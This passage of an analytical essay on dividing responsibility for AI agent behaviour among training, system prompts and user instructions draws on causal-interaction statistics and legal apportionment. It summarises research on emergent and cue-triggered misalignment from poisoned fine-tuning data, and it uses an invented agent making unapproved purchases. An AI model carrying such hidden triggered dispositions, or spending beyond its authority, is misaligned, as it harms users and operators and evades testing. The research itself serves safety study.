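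| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 16.4 (14.2 to 18.6) | 18.2 (15.9 to 20.4) | +1.8 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 17.1 (14.8 to 19.5) | 12.7 (10.5 to 14.9) | −4.4 |
| **Grok 4** | 14.8 (12.6 to 17.0) | 15.6 (13.4 to 17.8) | +0.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of the information prompt depends on the model. Their standard errors support this for Claude and GPT. The changes for these two models differ by 0.7 + 4.4 = 5.1 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 9.7, so chance is a fairly poor explanation for the interaction. But a crossover also requires Claude's effect to rise, and the interval for Claude's change runs from −2.6 to +4.0. The prompt may have done nothing for Claude. (These intervals treat the four estimates as independent. All four share a comparison group, so the correct intervals would be slightly narrower.)

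People also gave their opinions on a five-point scale, which can register a shift from strong to mild opposition. On this scale, the information prompt raised Claude's effect by 0.09 points (0.003 to 0.175) and lowered GPT's by 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18). The reversal is barely significant here and not significant on the yes-or-no measure that Chen and colleagues had planned to use.

In November they ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models from three of the companies. Each chatbot now argued against whatever view the person already held. The next table shows how much the information prompt changed the effect, again in percentage points:

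| The chatbot argued | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Against a higher minimum wage** | −8.2 (−12.4 to −4.0) | +6.1 (+1.8 to +10.4) |
| **For a higher minimum wage** | −22.0 (−32.5 to −11.5) | +8.9 (−2.5 to +20.3) |
| **Against in-state tuition** | −2.6 (−10.4 to +5.2) | −1.3 (−9.1 to +6.5) |
| **For in-state tuition** | −6.8 (−13.2 to −0.4) | −1.6 (−8.5 to +5.3) |

GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt in all four cases, while Claude did better only on the minimum wage. When the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, the prompt significantly reduced GPT-5's effect and significantly increased Claude's. But that is one case out of four, and in August the prompt had added only 0.4 points to the older Claude's effect when it argued the same position. There is good evidence that the prompt hurts GPT, but mixed evidence that it helps Claude.

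Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had tested the same information prompt on earlier models and found that it added 2.26 points compared with a plain prompt. On the newer models it added nothing overall. A prompt's average effect therefore depends on which models are tested, much as a share of variance does.

We can't conclude from these experiments that OpenAI's post-training caused GPT's drop, because they compare whole models, which differ in other ways too. GPT-5, for example, wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, against 769 for Claude and 579 for Grok. Operators can ignore this problem when choosing a model, since they choose whole models too.

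### How nine models change sides

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models to take sides on 24 political issues, such as the dispute over Kashmir. They then changed the prompt in four ways and counted the issues on which each model changed sides. Here are the counts for four of the models:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Grok-3-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek |
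|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Argument for the other side** | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Arguments for both sides** | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| **Question turned round** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Local language** | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Turning the question round means asking, for instance, whether Russia was *unjustified* in attacking Ukraine instead of justified. This was the most effective change for Grok, but it never made GPT-4o change sides. GPT-4o changed sides most often when the question was in a local language such as Greek or Turkish. Alali and colleagues infer that the effect of each method depends on the model.

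The counts are too small to establish much. If reversing the question were equally likely to change GPT-4o's and Grok's positions, all four changes would still fall on the same model one time in eight. Each position was also the majority of only three answers, at a setting that makes answers vary. Mistral-7B gave contradictory answers on 11 of the 24 issues when the direct question was only paraphrased, so some of the changes in the table are probably due to chance.

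The test with an argument for the other side isn't part of a crossed design, because the models didn't all receive the same instruction. A model that had sided with Greece over the Aegean islands read Turkey's argument, and one that had sided with Turkey would have read Greece's.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on a chosen set of examples, as developers do in post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to find out where language models get human-like cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an answer towards it. They measured anchoring by asking a model what level of some resource it would allocate, and then asking again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two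 versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

A bias score therefore measures the effect of changing the prompt, so if training changes the score, training and wording interact. The model T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after on a test of whether believable conclusions distort its judgement of valid arguments, so the interaction is 0.50 − (−0.03) = 0.53. Another model, OLMo, went from 0.04 to −0.32 on the same test, an interaction of −0.36.

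Fine-tuning thus changed the effect of wording in opposite directions in the two models. But the models had been fine-tuned on different data. T5 was trained on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues. To separate the effect of the data from that of the pretrained model, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset. They repeated this with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

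They then asked whether a model's 32 scores were more similar to those of models that shared its pretraining or its fine-tuning data. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, while the gap for fine-tuning data was only 4%. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, and they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

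Pretraining mattered more in this comparison, but neither factor separated the models well. On a measure where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and by fine-tuning data 0.03. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture. Both datasets were ordinary collections of helpful answers, and a more unusual one would probably have increased the influence of fine-tuning, just as stronger personas increased the prompts' share of the variance in the study by Bućan and colleagues.

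The swap also revealed an interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning. The choice of fine-tuning data made a visible difference among the OLMo models but hardly any among the T5 models. So even the effect of the developer's training may not divide neatly into a part from pretraining and a part from fine-tuning.

### The same examples with another instruction

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called *emergent misalignment* because the training examples contained only bad code.

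Tan and colleagues tested a remedy in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out after training. A model trained this way on the same insecure code behaved normally with no system prompt or with a standard one about being helpful. The usual explanation is that the added prompt already accounts for the bad code, so the model has less to learn about how to behave without that prompt.

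The effect of the training data thus depended both on an instruction present during training and on the instructions the model received later. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some extent.

Training and instructions are harder to separate because the same sentence can come from different parties. "You are evil" is part of the training if a developer puts it in the training examples, but it is the operator's instruction if an operator puts it in a system prompt. An operator who writes an innocent line about secure code could also trigger behavior that the developer's examples taught the model, without either of them knowing.

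### A disposition that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for more cases like this. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked it eight general questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a system prompt telling it to format the answer as Python code. The prompt contained no request for anything harmful.

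| Misaligned answers from GPT-4o | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | About 0% | 0% |
| **Fine-tuned on 90% insecure code** | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The interaction is at least 25.0 − 0.4 − 0 + 0 = 24.6 points, which is nearly the whole effect. The order of counting therefore matters even more than for the office-supply agent. We credit training with less than 2% of the rise if we change the training first, but with the whole rise if we add the prompt first.

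This is much stronger evidence about training than the persuasion experiments provide, because the models in both rows of the table started from the same pretrained model. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching and, as a control, others on secure code. Given a prompt about preparing class materials, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and the models trained on secure code almost never did. So the content of the examples mattered, not just the fine-tuning on code.

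The same teaching examples had almost no such effect on GPT-4o, which reached only 0.3% with the prompt about class materials. How strongly training and prompt interact can therefore depend on the starting model.

A user's message can also be the cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Users who mention fishing have done nothing wrong, and ordinary tests would not have warned the developer, because the model looked normal on questions that didn't mention the sea.

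With the coding prompt, raising the share of insecure code in the training data from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers only from 22.3% to 25.0%. On some individual questions, adding more insecure code made misaligned answers less common.

Later training can shrink the interaction. After GPT-4o learned from insecure code and then from 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the coding prompt was present, and about a tenth as many when it was absent. The rate of misalignment also depends on which model wrote the training examples. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that told it to. When tested with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to the eight general questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% of the time if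 GPT-4.1 had written them.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and few developers would knowingly train a model on poisonous recipes. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often commercial agents have such dispositions. But the experiments do show that a test with one prompt can completely miss an effect of training. They studied training data that mixes some bad examples with many good ones, and they point out that real data may contain such a mix, by accident or because someone planted the bad examples.

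### Instruction hierarchies as gates

Developers create other interactions deliberately. An *instruction hierarchy* is a rule for settling conflicts between the layers. An operator's instruction takes effect only if the developer allows it, and a user's instruction takes effect only if the developer and the operator both allow it. OpenAI's hard rules and Anthropic's limits on what operators may permit are parts of such hierarchies.

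The rule works like a gate. Let *u* be 1 if the user asks for something and 0 if not, and let *g* be 1 if the higher layers allow it and 0 if they don't. If *d* is the probability that the agent does it without being asked, and *a* is the probability when the user asks and the gate is open, then

p = d + u × g × (a − d)

Because *u* and *g* are multiplied, neither has any effect alone. An agent that is allowed to buy paper won't buy it unless someone asks for it, and a request has no effect if the operator has forbidden purchases. The entire effect, a − d, is therefore interaction, as it was for the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks.

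Real gates leak. In a fictional example, an operator either forbids purchases or allows them on request, and the user either asks for one or doesn't:

| Probability of a purchase | User doesn't ask | User asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator forbids purchases** | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Operator allows purchases** | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The interaction is 0.90 − 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.85. A perfect gate would keep the top right cell at 0.01, making the interaction 0.89. If the model ignored the operator completely, that cell would be 0.90 and the interaction would be zero. Additive causes would therefore be bad for an operator who relies on the hierarchy. The interaction divided by its largest possible value measures how well the gate works. Here that is 0.85 / 0.89, or about 96%.

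The persuasion experiments tested an instruction that developers evidently allow operators to give, which is to argue for one side of a political issue. The chatbots complied in every conversation in August and in all but one in November, when Claude discussed both sides instead. An experiment in which all the models comply can't show how they treat instructions that their developers forbid.

It is harder to tell when training has stopped instructions from having any effect. Alali and colleagues found two questions on which none of their changes to the prompt shifted any of the nine models' answers: whether Palestinians are oppressed, and whether the blockade of Qatar was justified. Training may have made the models unresponsive to instructions on these questions. But the prompts only offered arguments or rephrased the question, and none ordered a model to take the other side. The personas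 that Bućan and colleagues used were much more forceful, and they shifted every model's answers.

Dubiński and colleagues found a case in which a prohibition had the opposite of its intended effect. They used a dataset with 90 examples in which the user asks a personal question and requests an unusual answer format. The answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, for example by giving Wagner as a favourite composer. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 says its name is Hitler 31% of the time when the user asks for that format. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples.

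It worked in nine of ten training runs. These nine models almost never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. They also did so at substantial rates with the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", despite its prohibition. The models were apparently responding to this prompt's resemblance to the training prompt rather than to its meaning.

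An operator with such a model would have been safer writing no rule. But the results varied a lot between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave Hitler's name, while others gave it up to 90% of the time. A different sentence added during training stopped the behaviour unless the later system prompt was very close to it. So one can't assume that prohibitions usually backfire, but wording that controls the behaviour in one version of a model may not control it in the next.

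### Where the effects nearly add up

Training and instructions don't always interact strongly. For the November persuasion experiment, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each chatbot relied on named sources and numbers. The information prompt raised the average rating by 2.3 for Claude, 2.5 for Gemini, 2.7 for Grok and 3.1 for GPT-5. These rises are fairly similar, so we could predict the effect on one model quite well from the effects on the others.

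The same prompt's side effects varied much more between models. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 asked people about their own situation more than any other model. The information prompt reduced the rating for such questions by 1.2 for GPT-5 and by 0.3 for Claude and Grok, but raised it by 0.4 for Gemini. With the information prompt, GPT-5 also suggested fewer actions, such as calling a state representative. People changed their opinions more in conversations with more of these suggestions, but not in conversations with more sources. Chen and colleagues think this may explain why the information prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive, but they didn't assign the strategies at random, so this remains a guess.

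It makes sense that the models responded similarly in what the prompt asked for and differently in what it left open. Every developer trains models to follow a request for evidence. But no instruction covered what to do about personal questions once a model had been asked for evidence, so that depended on habits that each company's training had formed differently.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, looked for something like additivity inside models. They gave six open models the same texts or pictures with two different prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers. They asked what mathematical operation, the same for every text or picture, would turn the numbers from one prompt into the numbers from the other.

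The simplest operation is to add a fixed list of numbers. If that were enough, changing the prompt would have the same effect for every picture, so the effects of prompt and picture would be additive. Adding a fixed list, rotating the whole arrangement and stretching it uniformly together accounted for much of the change. Cheng and Kriegeskorte then replaced the numbers inside a running model to see whether its answers changed as they would with the other prompt. The simple operations helped, but only an operation that also mixed the numbers came close to reproducing the arrangement of pictures under the other prompt.

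This is partial evidence for additivity, and it concerns prompts and content, not prompts and training. A rotation is simple but not additive, because it moves different points by different amounts. The balance between the operations also varied from model to model.

Bigelow and colleagues modelled the effects of prompts and *activation steering* as adding up in log-odds. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state. Like training, steering changes the model and leaves the prompt alone, so one might expect the effects of training and prompts to add up in the same way.

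The experiment with insecure code can't rule out that the effects of fine-tuning and the coding prompt are additive in log-odds. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the prompt raised misaligned answers from under 0.4% to 25.0%, which multiplies the odds by more than 80. If the effects were additive, the prompt would multiply the odds for the original GPT-4o by the same factor. Suppose the original model gives a misaligned answer once in a million without the prompt. The prompt would then raise the rate to about one in 12,000, and a test with 100 answers to each of eight questions would very probably still show 0%, as it would if the prompt had no effect on the original model.

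One comparison is weak evidence against additivity. After GPT-4o had also learned from 10,000 helpful conversations, the coding prompt multiplied the odds by about 10 instead of more than 80. But that factor is based on only about ten answers with the prompt (0.41% of 2,400) and about one without it, so the true factor could be very different.

Even if the effects do add up in log-odds, any division of the number of misaligned answers still depends on the order of counting.

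### Crossing all three layers

The interaction to expect depends on the type of behaviour. If a prompt directly asks for something that all the developers train their models to provide, such as sources or a certain format, the effects of model and prompt may be nearly additive. Behaviour that nobody asked for needs a separate test with each model, as GPT's loss of persuasiveness suggests. Where a developer restricts a behaviour, the interaction should account for nearly all of the effect. A disposition left by bad training examples may not show until the prompt contains the words that trigger it. A large interaction is to be expected in the office-supply case, because nobody asked for the purchase and developers try to restrict unwanted purchases.

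A fuller test would vary the developer's training, the operator's system prompt and the user's instruction together. For the office-supply agent, that could mean training A or B, a system prompt that either says nothing about the card or requires approval for every purchase, and a plain or an urgent request. These make eight combinations. With the digits standing for training, system prompt and request in that order, the *three-way interaction* is

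y111 − y110 − y101 − y011 + y100 + y010 + y001 − y000

The three-way interaction measures whether the operator's rule weakens the link between urgent wording and purchases by the same amount under both trainings. If the rule weakens the link under training A but not under training B, the interaction will be large. Experiments that keep the system prompt fixed can't detect this.

The experiment with Hitler's biography comes close to this design. Dubiński and colleagues varied the training, the system prompt and the format the user requested. In models trained with the added system prompt, Hitler's name appeared nearly every time when that prompt and the unusual format were both present. It almost never appeared with the format alone, and without the format the models did nothing unusual. So the result depended on all three layers. But the researchers chose data that would produce a strange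 effect, and the models only answered questions.

A more informative test of ordinary agents would use two post-trainings that a developer might release, system prompts from working products, and tasks in which the agent can act. It would also need many runs, because with *n* runs per combination, the standard error of the three-way interaction can be as large as √(2/n). At 1,000 runs per combination, or 8,000 in all, the 95% interval could extend almost 0.09 on either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect an interaction as large as the 0.51 in the office-supply table, but the test could easily miss one of 0.05.

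## Dividing the joint part by a rule

Even perfect measurements of all four cells don't determine how to divide the part of an effect that two causes produce only together. We can always divide it with a sharing rule, such as giving each cause half. The shares then add up to 100%, but they depend on the rule as well as the data.

### Preventing 164% of cancers

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, try several sharing rules on lung cancer in people who smoke and also breathe in asbestos. They use the risks that Hilt and colleagues found in Norway, which differ very slightly from the figures in the epidemiologists' tutorial:

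| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **No smoking** | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| **Smoking** | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Out of 10,000 workers with both exposures, 451 get lung cancer. If none of them had smoked, only 67 would have got it, so removing smoking would prevent 384 cases, or 85%. Removing asbestos instead would leave 95 cases and prevent 356, or 79%, so the two percentages add up to 164%.

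The arithmetic is correct. Removing both exposures would prevent 439 cases, but 384 and 356 add up to 740, which is 301 more. The sum is larger because most of these cancers needed both exposures, and we have counted those cases twice. This excess equals the interaction, 451 − 95 − 67 + 12.

Vineis and Kriebel's *Causal models in epidemiology* describes a model that helps to explain the overlap. In this model, a disease starts when several causes together complete a "pie", and removing any slice prevents it. For example, some people inherit a shortage of the enzyme G6PD and have no symptoms until they eat fava beans, which give them severe anaemia but don't do this to anyone else. Removing the beans would prevent 100% of these attacks, and so would removing the gene, so the two percentages add up to 200%. For a disease that always needs three causes, the total would be 300%.

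### Causal types

To get shares that add up, Luo and colleagues consider what would have happened to each worker under all four combinations of smoking and asbestos. They call this pattern the worker's *causal type*. Each of the four outcomes is either cancer or no cancer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible types. An earlier paper from the same group, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, lists them all. In ten of the 16, adding an exposure would prevent a cancer in at least one situation. If we assume that this never happens, six types remain. One of them never gets cancer, so a worker who has both exposures and is ill must belong to one of the other five:

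| Type | When the worker gets cancer | Cases among the 451 | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synergistic** | Only with both exposures | 301 to 356 | 50% | 50% |
| **Parallel** | With either exposure or both | 0 to 55 | 50% | 50% |
| **Smoking-only** | Whenever he smokes | 28 to 83 | 100% | 0% |
| **Asbestos-only** | Whenever he breathes asbestos | 0 to 55 | 0% | 100% |
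| **Doomed** | Always | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns contain the sharing rule. If only one exposure made a difference to the worker, it gets the whole case, and if both contributed, each gets half. The 12 cases that would have occurred without either exposure go to the background, meaning everything else about the worker, such as age and genes.

Most of the counts are ranges because the four risks don't settle how many cases were parallel. If there were none, the other counts would be 301 synergistic, 83 smoking-only, 55 asbestos-only and 12 doomed. For every parallel case we add, we have to take away one smoking-only case and one asbestos-only case, and add a synergistic one, to keep all four risks the same. (The earlier paper used a second outcome and further assumptions to narrow this down, and estimated that 71% of the cases were synergistic and 4% parallel.)

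Fortunately, the equal split doesn't depend on the missing number. With no parallel cases, smoking gets 83 + 301/2 = 233.5 of the 451 cases, or 51.8%. Asbestos gets 55 + 301/2 = 205.5, or 45.6%, and the background gets the remaining 2.7%. Each added parallel case takes one whole case away from each exposure but gives it back as two halves, so the totals stay the same. With the first digit for smoking and the second for asbestos, the general formula is

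smoking's share = (y11 + y10 − y01 − y00) / (2 × y11)

Smoking gets the larger share only because it is more dangerous than asbestos when each acts alone. These shares, including smoking's 51.8%, are averages over many workers. Under this rule, smoking's share of one worker's cancer is 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Other rules for the same cancers

Luo and colleagues also try three rules that don't split each case so simply:

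| Sharing rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal split** | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| **"Balanced"** | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| **Smoking-oriented** | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2.4% |
| **Workplace-oriented** | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2.4% |

The balanced rule gives the background 40% of every synergistic case, to allow for the worker's own vulnerability. The workplace-oriented rule gives asbestos 60% of those cases, because an employer's negligence with asbestos may seem worse than a worker's smoking. Some results are ranges because the unknown number of parallel cases no longer cancels out.

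All four rules use the same data, but they don't all rank the same exposure first. The workplace-oriented rule gives asbestos 20% of the smoking-only cases for making the workplace hazardous, though by definition asbestos made no difference to those cancers. Similarly, the balanced rule gives each exposure 10% of the cancers that would have happened anyway. These shares might reflect reasonable judgements about who should pay, but they don't measure causation. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to people who know the field or the law.

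In online advertising, companies commonly credit a whole sale to the last click. If someone sees a display advert, later clicks on a search advert and then buys something, the search advert gets all the credit, even though display adverts make people respond more strongly to search adverts. A last-click rule for AI agents would always give the whole effect to the user.

The ranking depends less on the rule when the interaction is small. In an invented variation, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone to 4.00% and leave the other three risks unchanged. The interaction falls from 3.01 percentage points to 4.51 − 0.95 − 4.00 + 0.12 = −0.32, and asbestos ranks first under all four rules. But its share still varies from 45% under the balanced rule to about 87% under the workplace-oriented one.

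### When neither cause protects

The calculation depends most heavily on the assumption that neither exposure ever protects anyone. Luo and colleagues find this plausible for smoking and asbestos, and note that it fits the measured risks, which rise whenever either exposure is added. But this shows only that the exposures do more harm than good on average. The measured risks would still rise if asbestos prevented one cancer for every ten it caused. The same group acknowledges in the earlier paper that nobody can confirm the assumption directly from data, because each worker experiences only one of the four combinations of exposures.

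A crossover violates the assumption. In the earlier example of a written rule about a stored card, the rule made the old model buy more often without approval and the new model less often. If we put the example's four probabilities into the formula, it attributes 50% of the new model's unapproved purchases under the rule to the new model, −17% to the written rule and 67% to the background. These shares add up to 100%, but a share of −17% makes sense only as credit for purchases that the rule prevented.

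The assumption could fail for an agent even without a visible crossover. Urgent wording might raise the overall purchase rate from 0.05 to 0.60 and still prevent a few purchases, for instance by making the agent write to the courier at once instead of looking for other paper.

Luo and colleagues also assume that the exposures don't affect each other and that there is no confounding, meaning that workers with different exposures didn't already differ in their tendency to get cancer. Random assignment rules out confounding, so a crossed experiment on an agent can meet the second assumption more easily than a survey of workers can. But if an operator rewrites the system prompt in response to new training, one cause affects the other, which violates the first assumption.

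### The equal split for the office-supply agent

Out of 100 runs with training B and an urgent instruction, 60 end in an unwanted purchase. Two of these are background, since training A with a plain instruction leads to two purchases in 100 runs. Training B alone adds three and urgent wording alone adds four. The remaining 51 are the interaction, and each cause gets half of them:

| | Effect alone | Half the interaction | Total | Share of the 60 |
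|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training B** | 3 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 47.5% |
| **Urgent instruction** | 4 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 49.2% |
| **Background** | | | 2 | 3.3% |

Averaging over the two orders of counting gives the same shares. Training B adds 0.03 when we count it first and 0.54 when we count it second, an average of 0.285, which is 47.5% of 0.60. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, and it is now called the *Shapley value*. We can calculate it even when a cause sometimes protects against the effect, but then we can't read the results as shares of cases. With more than two causes, we average over every possible order.

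The table shows that training's 47.5% share comes mostly from the rule rather than the experiment. Training's effect alone accounts for 5 percentage points, and the other 42.5 come from the decision to halve the interaction. Training's share would be 90% under a rule that gave it the whole interaction and 5% under a rule that gave it none. Under the halving rule, any two causes that do little separately and a lot together will get about half each.

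A rule can also favour either side less crudely. Under the workplace-oriented rule, training gets the larger share, about 58%, if we treat training B like asbestos, but the urgent instruction gets about 59% if we treat that like asbestos. The developer's lawyer and the user's lawyer, who earlier disagreed about the order of counting, could also disagree about the rule.

The original four numbers imply that replacing training B would prevent 90% of the purchases, but someone who sees "training: 47.5%" in a report may expect it to prevent only about half.

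### Whether a fair rule answers Lewontin

Lewontin held that we can't assign quantities to the causes of a single event when those causes interact. A defender of sharing rules could reply that he gave up too early, because people often need shares that add up to 100%. A compensation fund, for example, can't pay 164% of a worker's losses. The equal split also gives nothing to a cause that never makes a difference and gives each additive cause exactly the difference it makes, and nobody can gain by insisting on a particular order of counting.

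The causal types also add facts. If the assumptions hold, at least 28 of the 451 cancers were smoking-only, and the equal split assigns all of those to smoking because asbestos made no difference to them. This is compatible with Lewontin's argument, which was about single events, but it shows that we can sometimes divide a large group of events by sorting them by causal type.

Sorting cases by causal type doesn't show how to divide the synergistic ones, which make up between 67% and 79% of the total, because each of those cancers needed both exposures. Two people could know every worker's causal type, agree on what would have happened under different exposures, and still disagree about whether to attribute 50% or 60% of a synergistic case to asbestos. No further fact about the worker would settle their disagreement.

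The sharing rule is a convention, but unlike the choice between metres and feet, it affects how the things being measured rank. Changing the rule changes which exposure comes first. The equal split also depends on what we count as one cause, as Braham and van Hees's measure does.

Lewontin's argument therefore still holds. A sharing rule can be a good way to divide a bill, especially if the parties agree on it before they know whom it favours, but it determines what each party should fairly pay, not what each cause did.

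### Injuries that courts can divide

Courts have to decide who pays even when causes interact. English judges start with whether the injury is divisible, a distinction Lord Phillips explains in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Asbestosis is *divisible* because more dust makes it worse. If several employers exposed a worker to dust, a court can make each pay for part of the disease, although Lord Phillips accepts that the division may be "rough and ready". Smoking more makes lung cancer more likely, but the cancer is *indivisible* because its severity doesn't depend on how much the person smoked.

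Asbestosis is roughly like the wall built by two bricklayers, because each employer's dust adds to the damage. An indivisible disease such as cancer has no separate parts to assign to each employer. An agent's unwanted purchase is more like a cancer, because the agent either places the order or doesn't.

Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by asbestos, is indivisible too. It usually appears decades after the exposure, and nobody can tell which fibres started it. Claimants normally have to show that they would more likely than not have escaped the harm if the defendant had behaved properly. A worker with several negligent employers might be unable to show this about any of them. In the Fairchild case of 2002, the House of Lords therefore made an exception for mesothelioma and held that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the risk.

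In Barker (2006), the Lords then held that each employer should pay in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that although the disease is indivisible, risk can be divided as finely as one likes, perhaps by the length and intensity of exposure. Parliament overturned this the same year. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any employer liable for a victim's mesothelioma is liable for all the damage, together with any others responsible.

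Depending on the rule, Enid Costello's employer owed anything from nothing to full damages. She worked in the office of a steel-drum factory from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The trial judge found that asbestos in the general air gave her a risk of 24 in a million, and that light exposure at the factory raised it to 28.39, an increase of 18%. Because the factory hadn't doubled her risk, he decided that it probably hadn't caused her disease, and he awarded nothing. Under Barker, the employer would have owed about 15% of the damages, since 4.39 of the 28.39 came from the factory. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held the employer liable, and the 2006 Act made it liable for all of the damage.

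So the employer's bill could be 0%, 15% or 100% on the same evidence about the dust. Luo and colleagues describe the decision as assigning full responsibility to the factory's asbestos, which is misleading if it suggests the judges found that the factory's dust caused the whole disease. They made no such finding, and the special rule exists because claimants can't prove that a particular employer's dust caused the disease at all.

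### Doubling the risk when causes interact

The trial judge's test is based on the fact that if an exposure more than doubles a risk, more than half of the cases among exposed people wouldn't have occurred without it. But when causes interact, more than one can pass the test. Smoking multiplies an asbestos-exposed worker's risk of lung cancer by 6.7, and asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by 4.7. If a worker exposed to both developed lung cancer, a court using this test could therefore find that each probably caused it.

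The wording of the test can matter even more. The UK Supreme Court recounts that Lady Justice Smith, in the Court of Appeal, described lung-cancer cases in which a worker wins if the risk from asbestos is more than double the risk from smoking. On the Norwegian figures, asbestos alone carries a risk of 0.67% and smoking alone 0.95%, so the worker would lose. She also stated the general test as whether the employer's exposure at least doubled the risk from other causes. Adding asbestos to smoking raises the risk from 0.95% to 4.51%, so the worker would win under that test. The results differ because only the second version counts the interaction.

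Lord Phillips rejected the doubling test for cases where two agents operate "cumulatively and simultaneously" in causing a disease, according to the case note *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd; Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore*. He would instead apply a rule from 1956, under which a defendant is liable for making a material contribution to the disease.

The UK Supreme Court also held that epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for finding causation. It would probably be reluctant to award 45.6% of a worker's damages using a figure calculated from four risks and a sharing rule.

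### Dividing liability by fault

Courts also divide liability by comparing how badly people behaved. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies and while self-employed, when he failed to take reasonable precautions. The lower courts reduced his widow's damages by 20% for this *contributory negligence*. The 20% reflects his share of the blame, not how much of an indivisible disease his own dust caused. As the UK Supreme Court notes, Lord Hoffmann treated causation and responsibility as separate questions. He said that whether another exposure came from a wrongdoer, nature or the victim himself shouldn't matter to the causal link, although it may matter when a court attributes responsibility.

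American courts call their version *comparative fault* or comparative responsibility. The American Law Institute published an influential account of it in 2000, in the apportionment volume of its Restatement (Third) of Torts. A court first divides the damages by causation where there is a reasonable basis for doing so. For example, if one driver broke a cyclist's arm and a second driver later broke her leg, each driver is liable for a different injury. The court then divides liability for any indivisible injury by assigning percentages of responsibility. These percentages depend on the nature of each party's risky conduct, including what the party knew or intended, and on how strongly that conduct is causally connected to the harm.

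Causal strength is one of the considerations, but the Restatement has no formula for turning it into a percentage. Two parties whose conduct was equally necessary for an accident can get very different percentages if one was reckless and the other briefly inattentive.

Suppose the unwanted paper in the office-supply case costs the company $1,000. If the developer had seen the rate of 0.60 in its own tests and released training B without a warning, a jury might assign 80% of the responsibility to the developer and 20% to the operator. If the developer had warned operators not to store a card and this operator ignored the warning, the jury might reverse those percentages. The user might get 0% in both cases. The jury would be dividing liability rather than causation, because the four probabilities in the table are the same in both cases.

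### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits about chatbots now raise these questions. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the company distributed a defective product, put profit before children's safety and failed to warn them of known dangers. Later that year, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said that Raine's misuse of it had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

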